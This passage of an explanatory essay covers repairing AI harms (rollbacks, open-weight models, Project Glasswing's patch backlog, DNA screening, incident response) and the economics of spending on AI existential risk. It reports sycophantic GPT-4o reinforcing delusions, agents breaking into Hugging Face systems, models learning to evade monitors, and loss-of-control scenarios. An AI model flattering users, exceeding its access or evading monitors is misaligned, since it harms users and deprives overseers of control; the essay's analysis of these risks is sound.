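A company that goes back to an earlier version of a model also brings back that version's faults. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* discusses *Rolling Stone*'s account of people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced. It argues that the GPT-4o update made the problem much worse, but that the problem had already been going on for some time. Rolling back works best when the harm is new and the company still has a version without it.

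### Models that nobody can recall

If OpenAI had released that update as an open-weight model, it could still have published a corrected version a few days later. But people who liked the flattering version could have kept it, and businesses that had built products on it might never have heard about the correction.

Open-weight models have already caused much worse harm. Bernardi and colleagues mention fake sexual images of real people, made without their consent, and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Police can prosecute those who make such images, and websites can remove them, but the models that produced them remain available. Some safeguards are harder to strip out than others, such as *unlearning*, in which a developer tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model rather than train it to refuse certain requests. But the developer has to do this before publishing the model,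 so it is little use against dangers discovered afterwards.

Some harms from an open model may still be reversible even though its release is not. A criminal who uses the model to write fraudulent emails still has to get them past the same filters as everyone else, and a bank may be able to refund the victim. Publishing a model is much more dangerous if it could help someone do damage that such measures can't block or repair. A developer that is unsure which kind of model it has could offer it as an online service for several months before publishing the parameters. This staged release would give the developer time to find and correct mistakes, but it wouldn't reveal what people can do once they have removed the safeguards, so the developer would also need a red team to remove them and test the model before publication.

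Staged release also gives defenders a head start. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that widely available models may lag behind the best ones, so defenders could fix software with the best models before attackers have anything similar. In 2026, Anthropic tried this on a large scale.

### Project Glasswing

To repair a software flaw, somebody first has to find it, check that it is real and report it to the *maintainers*, the people who look after the code. The maintainers then publish a corrected version, or *patch*, which every user has to install. AI can speed up the search for flaws a great deal, but the other steps still depend largely on people.

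On 7 April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to release publicly because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Project Glasswing to Use AI to Fix Software Bugs With AI* reports that Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. One of the first discoveries was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system designed to be especially secure. An attacker could have used the flaw to crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

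By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company wrote that progress had been limited by how quickly people could find flaws, but now depended on how quickly they could verify, disclose and patch them. In June it invited about 150 more organisations to join the project, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

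Some large organisations have benefited from the project. Engadget's *Anthropic says Mythos has already found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities* reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, about ten times as many as it had found in an older version using another Claude model. Cloudflare, which protects and delivers a large share of the world's websites, found 2,000 flaws in its systems, 400 of them serious.

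Open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse, has been much slower to benefit. Volunteers maintain much of it, though large companies depend on it too. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, preserves Anthropic's count for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the count for 2 November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects told of flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws disclosed to them | 1,596 | 5,087 |
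| Flaws patched, to Anthropic's knowledge | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Flaws disclosed but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws patched doubled, but the backlog almost tripled. Maintainers patched 532 flaws in those 164 days, or a little over three a day. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws. They may have fixed some without telling the company, so the actual backlog could be somewhat smaller.

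The number of fixed flaws could also be lower than Anthropic's dashboard shows. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger on the same date. The dashboard's figure is almost three times as high, and it is unclear why. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but the trend it found is hard to dismiss. Between early September and early November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings to its total, while the ledger gained 15 fixes.

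Most of those findings are unconfirmed. In October, Anthropic said it had found more than 29,000 possible flaws, of which people had reviewed about 6,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Anthropic therefore began offering maintainers a tool to scan their own projects and check the results themselves. It also sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports to maintainers who had asked for all findings.

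This gets warnings out sooner but moves the work of checking them to people who may already be overworked. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program that much other software uses, rejected 19 of 34 published reports for not describing real vulnerabilities. They confirmed six as low in severity and had yet to assess the other nine. Curl may be unusual, because experts have been searching its code for years. Outside firms that checked a large sample of Anthropic's more serious findings in the spring confirmed 90.6% of them, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*. Even so, some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down.

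VulnCheck also found 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and evidence that attackers had exploited two of them. VulnCheck sees this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But the low number of exploited flaws could also mean that defenders fixed many of the others before attackers could use them, which was the purpose of the project.

### After the patch

A patch protects only the people who install it. For example, Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, security code used in billions of devices, that would have let attackers run convincing fake banking sites. The maintainers have fixed it, but each manufacturer that uses the code still has to put the new version into its own products and get it to customers.

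Suppose 100,000 machines have a flaw, and each week owners patch a tenth of the machines that are still vulnerable. About 66,000 remain vulnerable after four weeks, and about 28,000 after twelve. Meanwhile, attackers can work out what the flaw was by comparing the old code with the new, and AI makes this much faster. OpenAI found that its Astra model could write working attacks for every flaw in a standard test of known flaws. A month's delay may have been tolerable when few attackers had the skill to use a new flaw, but it is much riskier when a model can do the work for them.

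The US National Security Agency warned in 2026 that attackers were using AI to automate every stage of an intrusion, and that unpatched systems were among the main weaknesses they exploited (ExecutiveGov, *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats*, 2026). The agency mostly repeated old advice to keep a list of what is on the network, install patches, and require a second proof of identity at login. These measures also limit the damage from flaws that nobody has found yet, because an intruder who gets into one machine has more trouble reaching the next.

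Defenders vary widely in how well they contain attacks. In August 2026, the American cybersecurity agency CISA described test attacks on two infrastructure organisations that had asked for them. Bennet (2026), in *CISA Publishes Critical Infrastructure Red Team Findings*, reports that at one organisation the testers broke into several workstations and spread to other systems without the security staff raising an alarm. At the other, staff caught and isolated the first intrusion. Two volunteers are too few to show what is typical, but the difference between them suggests that existing methods can provide good defence.

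Defenders are therefore keeping up with AI in finding flaws but falling behind in fixing them. Organisations with plenty of engineers may well end up safer than before, while a small hospital that installs updates twice a year will probably be less safe.

### Pathogens

Biological defences have to work earlier, because a pathogen spreads without further help from the person who released it. One of the most important is *DNA synthesis screening*. Laboratories often order DNA from companies that make it to a specified sequence. Companies that screen compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins, and check that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. If an order matches, an employee asks questions or refuses it. In Bernardi and colleagues' terms, this is avoidance, and it works equally well whether the buyer learned what to order from an AI or from a textbook.

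Screening has gaps. A buyer can look for a company that doesn't screen, split an order among several companies, or use a benchtop DNA synthesizer. AI has added another, since it can redesign a dangerous protein so that its sequence no longer resembles the original.

In October 2025, Microsoft scientists and their partners reported in *Science* that they had tested this gap by using AI tools to redesign 72 toxins and other proteins of concern. Screening software missed many of the new versions. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97% of the versions that the scientists judged most likely to work. The scientists never made the proteins, so they could not say how many would have been dangerous. In this case the defence could be updated in time, largely because defenders found the weakness first and fixed it before the findings were published.

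If screening fails, the next defence is to detect the outbreak early. Doctors can report unusual illnesses, and health agencies can test sewage for the genetic material of known pathogens. *Metagenomic sequencing* reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can reveal a pathogen that nobody was looking for. It costs more than testing for known pathogens, and analysts have to find the few worrying fragments among many harmless ones.

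Existing systems can be slow to detect even a well-known pathogen. A genetic study published in 2025 found that H5N1 bird flu had probably entered American dairy cattle around the end of 2023. Officials did not confirm it in cattle until late March 2024.

A delay like that could be disastrous with a new human disease. Suppose infections double every five days and health officials notice the outbreak at 100 cases. Governments and vaccine organisations aim to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat, though the first Covid vaccines took about eleven months. If nothing slowed the spread, the 100 cases would become about 100 million in 100 days. If officials noticed the outbreak 15 days sooner and used the extra time to stop people infecting one another, the number on any given date would be an eighth as large. A vaccine can't contain such an outbreak by itself, so at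 first governments would have to rely mostly on isolation and the respirators that Anthropic wants them to stockpile.

These defences are much harder to judge than software defences, because nobody can release a dangerous pathogen to test a health system the way security staff can attack their own network. The screening study shows that one defence can adapt to AI when its makers get a warning. It gives no assurance about outbreak detection, or about companies that don't screen.

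### Stopping an agent and restarting it

An AI agent that exceeds its limits is usually easier to stop than a pathogen, if its operator is ready. Under the voluntary practices that NIST and two security agencies published in October 2026, operators should shut down the affected run automatically and pause similar agents, National Law Review explains. They should also cancel any passwords or access keys the agent obtained and search for hidden ways it could return. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that operators should have a shutdown policy for when a monitor fails or somebody tampers with it.

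Operators should preserve the evidence, including the model's parameters and records of actions that a safeguard blocked. Humans should verify the main facts. If investigators use AI, at least some of it should come from a different model family than the agent's, presumably because a closely related model might share the agent's faults.

Before restarting, the operator should rebuild the system from verified copies and test the monitors, network limits and shutdown controls. It should also replay the incident to check whether the new controls would have caught it. Otherwise, it might fix the flaw the agent used but leave the agent free to find another.

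Recovery is harder if the incident happened during training, because the model may learn from the response. If a developer penalises only the break-ins that its monitor catches, the model may learn to avoid the monitor. The agencies therefore advise developers to design a recovery that neither reinforces the bad behaviour nor makes it harder to detect. The danger is real, but developers don't yet have a dependable way to check that a recovery has avoided it.

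Most of this advice is useful only to whoever runs the agent. Hugging Face could close off its own systems when OpenAI's agents broke in, but only OpenAI could switch off the agents.

Even operators would struggle to contain some harms. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, and one gap listed in its report, according to ExecutiveGov, is that cutting off a single computer may not stop an agent. For example, a company's travel-booking agent might be able to use email, a payment account and online storage. If it starts behaving strangely, disconnecting one employee's laptop won't stop it, because the agent runs elsewhere and can still spend money. Responders have to withdraw its permissions in each of those services, and many companies have no full list of what their agents can access.

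Investigators also have trouble reproducing an incident, because the same AI system may behave differently under similar conditions. The records they need may be scattered among the model's developer, a reseller and a cloud company, none of which has to hand them over unless a contract requires it. MeriTalk adds that the records may contain private information, so keeping everything for investigators creates another risk. Workshop participants also warned that agents may do damage faster than people can react. In that case, the operator has to decide beforehand what its systems will shut down automatically.

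NIST plans to update its standard guide to incident response. The first part would cover cyberattacks on AI systems, and a possible second part would cover harm from misuse, malfunction or other unintended actions. The second part matters more for unforeseen harms. The insulin shortage, for example, involves no cyberattack, so the first part would be little help to the pharmacies. NIST has set no deadline for either part.

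### Which harms can wait for repair

Repairing harm afterwards is a reasonable plan if someone can stop the cause before the damage grows too large and the victims can recover most of what they lost. The harms discussed so far differ widely in how well they meet these two conditions.

| Harm | Who can stop it | What may remain | Does repair afterwards suit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault in a hosted model | The developer, within days | Choices that users made on bad advice | Mostly |
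| Price rises caused by algorithms | The sellers or a regulator | Little, if customers get refunds | Yes |
| Clinicians' loss of skill | Hospitals, by retraining staff | Tumours missed in the meantime | Yes, if someone measures the loss |
| Insulin shortage | Pharmacies and wholesalers | Injury to patients who went without | Only if there is a reserve |
| Flaw in widely used software | The maintainers, then every user | Stolen data and disrupted services | Only where users install patches quickly |
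| Misuse of an open-weight model | Nobody can withdraw the model | Anything from spam to mass casualties | Only if defences elsewhere can cope |
| Engineered pandemic | Health authorities, slowly | Deaths on a large scale | No |
| Loss of control of a very capable AI | Possibly nobody | Possibly everything | No |

Even a manipulated election can be partly repaired. Bernardi and colleagues note that Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have rerun elections, but they advise caution because a rerun can itself damage trust.

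For the first three harms in the table, the case for releasing systems and correcting them later is strong. The insulin shortage and the software flaw are intermediate cases, because repair works only if somebody has paid for the reserve or the engineers in advance. For a pandemic or a loss of control, most of the effort has to come before the harm occurs. That doesn't always require heavy prevention, since screening DNA orders restricts one dangerous purchase without restricting AI models. Loss of control has no equivalent checkpoint that everyone agrees on, which is why the dispute over restricting AI development is mostly about that risk.

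Some harms could also move down the table over time. Bernardi and colleagues describe a gradual loss of control in which companies, governments and armies hand more and more decisions to AI because it seems to do better. They propose removing AI systems from important roles when they make bad decisions. A hospital or ministry can do that in the first year, while its experienced staff are still there, but after ten years it may have nobody left who knows how to do the job.

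## How much spending a given risk justifies

Nobody can repair an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI afterwards, so governments have to decide how much to spend on protection without knowing whether the harm will come. They make similar decisions about road barriers and air pollution. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applied the usual method for such decisions to AI. He asked what the United States should pay to reduce AI's *existential risk*, which in his calculations means the chance that AI kills everyone.

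### The price of a small risk

American agencies judge safety measures partly by the *value of a statistical life*, the sum they will pay to avert one expected death. They estimate it mainly from wages. Suppose 10,000 workers each want an extra $1,000 a year to do a job that adds a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying that year. On average, one of them will die, and together they receive $10 million for taking that risk. The US Department of Transportation used a figure of $11.8 million in 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million, according to Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*

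Jones values a life at $10 million. If AI has a 1% chance of killing a person, removing that risk is worth 1% × $10 million, or $100,000. American GDP is only about $85,000 per person per year, so the country would be willing to give up more than a year's output. It wouldn't have to pay all at once, because the money protects the rest of each person's life, perhaps 40 years or more. Jones suggests that spending 5–10% of income a year could be appropriate if the danger comes once in the next 10 to 20 years and the money removes the risk.

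The $100,000 figure extrapolates far beyond the wage data. The workers showed how much extra pay they wanted for a risk of 1 in 10,000, but many of them could not pay a hundred times that amount to avoid a risk of 1 in 100. Jones allows for this in his full model, where each further sacrifice hurts more than the last.

He uses the Covid-19 pandemic to make such sums seem less strange. The disease carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%, and the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back their economic activity. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. If Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP because of Covid, they might reasonably spend a similar share to reduce the risk from AI.

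The comparison is suggestive but weak, as Jones partly concedes. The pandemic was short, and there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. In an earlier study, he and two colleagues calculated that society would have paid far more, 28% of GDP, to avoid a disease that killed 0.44% of people. Lashkari adds in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* that Covid's deaths and the costs of fighting it were well defined, while it is less clear what an investment against AI risk would consist of. People who stayed at home in April 2020 knew how this made infection less likely, whereas an official with $100 billion for AI safety could not buy anything as dependable.

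### Jones's model

In the model, one average person stands for the whole country. This person has an income *y* and divides it between consumption *c* and spending on safety *x*. At the end of the period, which lasts ten years in the main version, AI either kills everyone or it doesn't. The person chooses *x* to make the following sum as large as possible:

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y

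Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consumption now, and δ(x) is the probability of extinction if the person spends *x* on safety. V is the value of the rest of life, which β reduces slightly because it comes later. Spending more on safety lowers the first term and raises the second.

At the best level of spending, moving one more dollar in either direction brings no gain. Economists call this the *first-order condition*:

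u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

The left side is the satisfaction lost by consuming one dollar less. The right side is the fall in the probability of extinction that the dollar buys, multiplied by the value of the life it protects. The person should spend more if the right side is larger, and nothing if it is smaller even for the first dollar.

Jones rearranges this to give the share of income to spend, *s*:

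s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption. Americans consume about $56,000 each per year, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. Jones guesses that effectiveness is at least 0.01, which means that 1% more spending would lower the risk by at least 0.01% of its current level. If the risk is 1%, multiplying effectiveness, risk and the value of life gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%. In a draft from January 2025, Jones wrote that spending at least this share of GDP was "likely optimal". By March he had changed this to "could be optimal".

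To get fuller results, he needs a rule for how the risk falls as spending rises:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

δ₀ is the starting risk, φ is the largest share of it that spending could remove, and α sets how quickly spending removes it. Each additional dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before, and no amount of spending can bring the risk below (1 − φ)δ₀. In the baseline, the starting risk is 1% and spending could remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75%. The baseline gives no weight to future generations.

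### What the model recommends

On these assumptions, Jones finds that the country should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. He then changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
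| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| Money can remove at most 80% of the risk | 20.8 | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57% |
| Life valued at $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| Life valued at $15 million | 20.2 | 0.62% |
| Danger comes after 5 years | 16.9 | 0.78% |
| Danger comes after 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
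| One future generation counts | 29.5 | 0.56% |

When spending is more effective, the best budget can be smaller. If spending a year's GDP would remove 80% of the removable risk, the best share of GDP to spend falls to 12.5%, because less money is needed to remove most of that risk.

Nobody knows the right values, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random. The starting risk, for example, ranged from 0 to 2%, and the removable share from 0 to 100%. On average, the best level of spending was 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the simulations and zero in 33.1%. The average rose to 18.4% when Jones also counted one future generation, and to 20.7% when the starting risk could be as high as 10%.

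Jones chose the ranges and made every value within them equally likely, so the percentages show how the answer depends on the assumptions. The 65% is therefore not the probability that the country should spend at least 1% of GDP. The best budget is zero mostly in cases where the risk is very low or spending does little to reduce it. In the baseline, making either the removable share or the effectiveness of spending five times smaller reduces the best budget to zero.

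In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said he could not give an exact figure, but that the right one was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". He suggested at least 1% of GDP, which is more than $310 billion a year.

### Ten years of costs counted as one

The percentages in the table look much too high, even on Jones's own assumptions. He calculates that removing all of the removable risk in the baseline would be worth about 60% of one year's GDP. But spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 158% of a year's GDP, more than twice that value, and removes only two-thirds of that risk.

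The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The model treats ten years as one period and sets income for the whole period at 1, but it values a life at 180, which is the figure for single years of consumption. The figure for ten-year periods would be 18. With that correction, even the first dollar of safety spending in the baseline returns less than a dollar of benefit, so the best budget is zero.

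Calculating in dollars gives the same answer. Spending a year's GDP would cost each person about $85,000 and lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth 0.25% × $10 million, or $25,000. The first dollars spent reduce risk more than the average dollar does, but not by enough to justify their cost. The simulations use the same formula, so their averages should fall a lot too.

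Some spending could still be justified, because the baseline is very pessimistic about what money can do. It assumes that about $29 trillion would reduce the risk by only a quarter of a percentage point. In slides from August 2025, Jones called it straightforward to justify spending $100 billion, or a third of 1% of GDP. To be worthwhile, spending that much every year for ten years would have to cut a 1% risk to about 0.97%. Under the baseline assumptions, it would achieve less than half of that reduction, but somewhat more effective projects would achieve all of it. So $100 billion a year is still justified after the correction if such projects exist, while justifying 8% or 16% of GDP would require far more effective ones.

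### Separating the risk from what money can do about it

The value-of-life calculation is easier to use without the rest of the model. The United States has about 340 million people. Suppose AI has a 1% chance of killing them all within 20 years, and a research programme would cut that chance by a tenth, to 0.9%. On average, this would save 340,000 lives, worth $3.4 trillion, or $170 billion a year over the 20 years. If the original risk is 0.01%, cutting it by a tenth is worth $1.7 billion a year. However large the risk, the calculation justifies no spending on research that doesn't reduce it.

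| Chance that AI kills everyone within 20 years | Research halves it | Research cuts it by a tenth | Research cuts it by a hundredth | Research changes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $850 billion a year | $170 billion a year | $17 billion a year | $0 |
| 0.1% | $85 billion a year | $17 billion a year | $1.7 billion a year | $0 |
| 0.01% | $8.5 billion a year | $1.7 billion a year | $170 million a year | $0 |

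These sums are upper limits, before any discount for benefits that come late. If the government can get the tenth for $5 billion a year, it should pay $5 billion, not $170 billion. A second $5 billion will usually achieve less than the first, so it needs its own justification.

Public argument is mostly about which row of the table is right, but choosing the wrong column distorts a budget just as much. Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, put two question marks over Jones's guess of 0.01 for effectiveness. With that guess, the calculation gives about $1,000 per person. The baseline gives about 16% of $86,000, or nearly $14,000. Neither figure is based on a measurement of what safety spending has achieved.

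The few published guesses at how much safety a dollar buys differ widely. Shulman and Thornley propose a ten-year package against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They estimate that it would cost less than $400 billion and lower the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. That rate equals a quarter of a percentage point per $1 trillion, nearly thirty times as much safety per dollar as Jones assumes in his baseline. They defend the 0.1 only by asking readers to imagine a thousand versions of the world and consider whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them.

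If Shulman and Thornley are right, the package passes the normal test for public spending. They value a life at $7 million, the lowest of the Transportation Department's figures, and count only American lives. Even after they discount the benefits by 7% a year for ten years, the total is $646 billion. But most of the money would go to defences against pandemics. They allow up to $10 billion over the decade for research on AI safety and governance, about a three-hundredth of what 1% of GDP would provide in that time. Their argument is a good case for spending more to prevent catastrophes in general, but it doesn't show that AI research could use hundreds of billions of dollars well.

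Some safety spending might even do harm. In the forum discussion *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a commenter who had not read Jones's paper asked what it assumed about risk reduction per dollar, and pointed out that many people who work on AI risk accuse others in the field of making it worse. Lashkari argues that this could happen because safety spending is hard to separate from spending on AI itself. If researchers find a way to make a model follow instructions more reliably, the model becomes safer but also easier to sell, and its developer may build the next one sooner.

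In *I think we will be ok*, Gans goes further and says that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow AI's improvement dramatically. If he is right, reducing the risk would mainly mean giving up benefits of AI, and a research budget would not address it. Gans, an economist, thinks such a slowdown won't happen because AI is too valuable. His claim that only a slowdown would work is roughly what Yudkowsky and Soares believe about misaligned superintelligence, but it is clearly wrong about misuse. The update to DNA screening software, for instance, worked without slowing AI. Governments can therefore judge what they get from spending on that kind of defence much better than what they get from funding research on controlling future systems.

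### Using a probability that nobody can check

Narayanan and Kapoor object to the other half of the calculation, the estimate of the risk. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they accept that evidence of an existential risk may come too late. But they note that governments still have to choose among risks, and give little attention to some, such as alien invasion. Because there are no past cases to count, the 1% in Jones's formula is an opinion. If the true figure is 0.01%, a budget based on 1% will be a hundred times too large.

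Jones chose a figure well below the median in the survey of AI researchers, but this only helps if the survey is informative. Lashkari gives several reasons to doubt that it is, including overconfidence and the framing of the questions. He quotes a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, who complained that many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who already fear extinction. Shulman and Thornley mention that answers to an earlier survey changed implausibly when the wording changed slightly.

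Even so, Shulman and Thornley think that the estimates often don't have to be accurate, because the risk only has to exceed some low value. For example, a $10 billion programme is worth its cost if it lowers each American's chance of dying by about three in a million. A government can ask whether that reduction is plausible without deciding whether the total risk is 1% or 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor could rightly reply that nobody can tell three in a million from zero, but the question is now more specific, and a reviewer can at least examine the programme's plan and ask how it would prevent a death.

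Refusing to spend also depends on a judgement about the risk. Aryeh Englander made a similar point in a comment at AI Snake Oil, the earlier name of Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter. He wrote that if forecasts are too unreliable to justify restricting AI, they are also too unreliable to support a confident claim that restrictions would increase the danger. He wanted policies that do some good across a range of possible risks, and did not conclude that governments should restrict AI.

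Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is much weaker against a research grant than against a ban, because they already support more research funding and a grant doesn't restrict anyone's freedom as requiring a licence to develop AI would. The objection still matters for the size of the grant, since a large one takes money from schools or hospitals, and the people who lose that money can reasonably ask for a stronger justification than a survey.

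Governments can justify some defences against AI harms without estimating the risk from AI, because those defences also reduce a risk with a historical record. Shulman and Thornley note that a pandemic as damaging as Covid has happened about once a century, and that Covid cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Cutting the annual chance of another from 1% to 0.8% is therefore worth $32 billion a year. This benefit can justify spending on vaccines and disease monitoring even if AI never helps anyone make a biological weapon, and the same defences would already be in place if it did.

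Lashkari also raises the possibility of considering a range of probabilities and choosing the policy that does best under the worst of them. Whether this rule favours a larger budget depends on what the worst case is. If it is a high risk that money can't reduce, the rule gives no reason to spend anything.

### What people have paid to avoid extinction

Another way to decide how much to spend on a risk is to look at what countries have spent on similar dangers. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025) does this for asteroids. In 2022, NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a harmless asteroid and changed its path, which showed that people might be able to deflect a dangerous one. Chevalier guesses that such work has halved the risk of an asteroid that would devastate the United States. Over ten years, that is a reduction of about 12 in a million, or roughly 4,000 expected American lives.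 The work cost about $3 billion, on a generous estimate, or around $0.75 million per life. That is a tenth of the $7.5 million that Chevalier takes as Jones's benchmark for a life ten years from now.

At that price, cutting a 1% AI risk by a tenth would be worth about $13 billion a year over 20 years, instead of $170 billion. But low spending on asteroids doesn't prove that Americans care less about dying with everyone else. Chevalier suggests that the public may find it hard to judge very small probabilities. If so, the country may be spending too little on asteroids as well. She finds it hard to dispute Jones's main conclusion that society should invest significantly in reducing AI risk.

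Her other explanation, which matters more for AI, is that each government has a reason to let another one pay, because people everywhere benefit when a country deflects an asteroid or makes AI safe. European countries have spent about half as much per person on asteroid defence as the United States, and most other countries have spent almost nothing. Shulman and Thornley see an opportunity for countries to cooperate. A programme that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points is too expensive for the United States alone on their cautious assumptions, but would be worth buying for a group of countries that shared the cost.

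### Harms that the calculation leaves out

A calculation based on deaths leaves out the value of preventing harms that kill nobody. Lashkari mentions mass unemployment, a concentration of economic and political power, and the loss of the satisfaction people get from work. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, argue that if AI is a normal technology, such damage becomes far more important than catastrophes. A government that used only Jones's formula would spend nothing to address the German fuel prices, and would count the insulin shortage only if patients died.

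The government can account for unforeseen AI harms by estimating the total expected loss, without predicting what the next accident will be. Suppose AI accidents of all kinds have a 10% chance each year of costing the country $20 billion. The expected loss is $2 billion a year. If an office that monitors AI systems and responds to accidents reduces that loss by a quarter, it is worth up to $500 million a year. These estimates should improve with time, because smaller accidents happen often enough to leave a record. After ten years, the government would have some past cases to base its estimates on, which Narayanan and Kapoor say are missing for extinction risk.

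Jones's formula requires a probability for a specific disaster, which nobody can give for an unforeseen one. But people can estimate how often surprises of any kind occur and how much a faster response would save. Spending on keeping agents' logs, shutting systems down quickly or training incident investigators may reduce dozens of risks slightly. Those small benefits add up, but they are easy to miss if each budget has to address a single risk.

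Effects on jobs and political power are harder to value in dollars. Economists can estimate lost wages, but any dollar figure for a weakened court system or a lost vocation would be mostly invented. A government will probably do better to decide openly how much weight to give these effects than to hide that decision in a formula.

### Research that changes a decision

Research can be worth paying for even if it doesn't reduce a risk by itself, because it may stop a government from making an expensive mistake. Economists call this the *value of information*.

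Suppose a safeguard costs $500 billion and would cut a 1% extinction risk by a tenth, a reduction worth $3.4 trillion, but there is only a 10% chance that the risk exists. The expected benefit is 10% of $3.4 trillion, or $340 billion, which is less than the cost, so a government that has to decide now should not buy it. If a study could first show whether the risk was real, the government would buy the safeguard only when it was needed. It would gain a net $2.9 trillion in one case out of ten, so the study is worth up to $290 billion. Even a study with a 1% chance of settling the question is worth $2.9 billion.

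The less a government knows about a risk, the more a good study can change its mind. This is a strong argument for early research, and it partly answers the objection that nobody knows the probabilities. In Narayanan and Kapoor's asteroid example, astronomers' measurements replaced a 2% chance of impact with a definite answer.

A study of a risk has no value if its results arrive after the government must decide, or if the government would do the same thing whatever the results were. A study of whether AI agents deceive their operators is worth little if every company has already committed to using the agents. Most studies also produce uncertain results, which are worth less than clear ones and can do more harm than good if people trust them too much.

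Research can also show which kinds of spending work. A government could give several teams $20 million each to build monitors for AI agents, secretly stage 100 break-ins, and count how many each monitor caught. It would then have evidence about effectiveness, the figure that Lashkari marked with two question marks, though it still wouldn't know the probability of extinction. It could spend $200 million on the best monitor, or stop if none of them worked. Such tests are much harder to design for a superintelligent system that doesn't exist yet, so this evidence will accumulate faster for ordinary misuse and accidents than for loss of control.

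### What "in proportion to risk" can mean

Spending on an AI risk should depend on how much the money would reduce it, so a danger ten times as likely does not necessarily justify ten times the money. Suppose one danger has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and another $1 billion of research would lower that chance to 0.999%. A second danger has a 0.1% chance of killing everyone, and the same money would lower it to 0.09%. Counting only Americans, the money would save about 3,400 expected lives if spent on the first danger and 34,000 if spent on the second.

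It makes sense to say that a risk justifies a certain amount of spending if this means that spending should rise with the harm the next dollar can prevent. A government would then compare programmes by their expected benefit per dollar, and fund each one until the next dollar would do more good elsewhere. It would count deaths, money and whatever else it had decided to value, along with the chance that research would improve a later decision. Large risks would still attract attention, because reducing one by a small percentage can save many people. They would also justify more effort to find something that works when nothing yet does.

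This method can't produce a single correct budget for AI. Reasonable people can disagree a hundredfold about the risk of extinction and at least thirtyfold about how much spending would reduce it, so a figure such as 8% of GDP is far more precise than the evidence supports. But the method is still useful for spotting bad proposals. If a department wants $2 billion a year for 20 years to deal with a 0.01% risk of extinction, it has to explain why it expects to remove more than a tenth of that risk, since removing a tenth is worth only $1.7 billion a year.

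## What is spent now and how money could follow risk

A government needs to know what it and others already spend on AI risks before it decides whether to spend more. Published figures give only a rough idea, because the largest are pledges without dates, others are budgets that may still change, and AI companies seldom say what they spend on safety.

### The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion

The biggest sum comes from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. In October 2025 it pledged $25 billion for curing diseases and for "AI resilience", its name for work that reduces AI's risks. The pledge had no time frame, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). In June 2026 Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who runs the resilience programme, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* only that the foundation expected to invest the money "in the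 years ahead".

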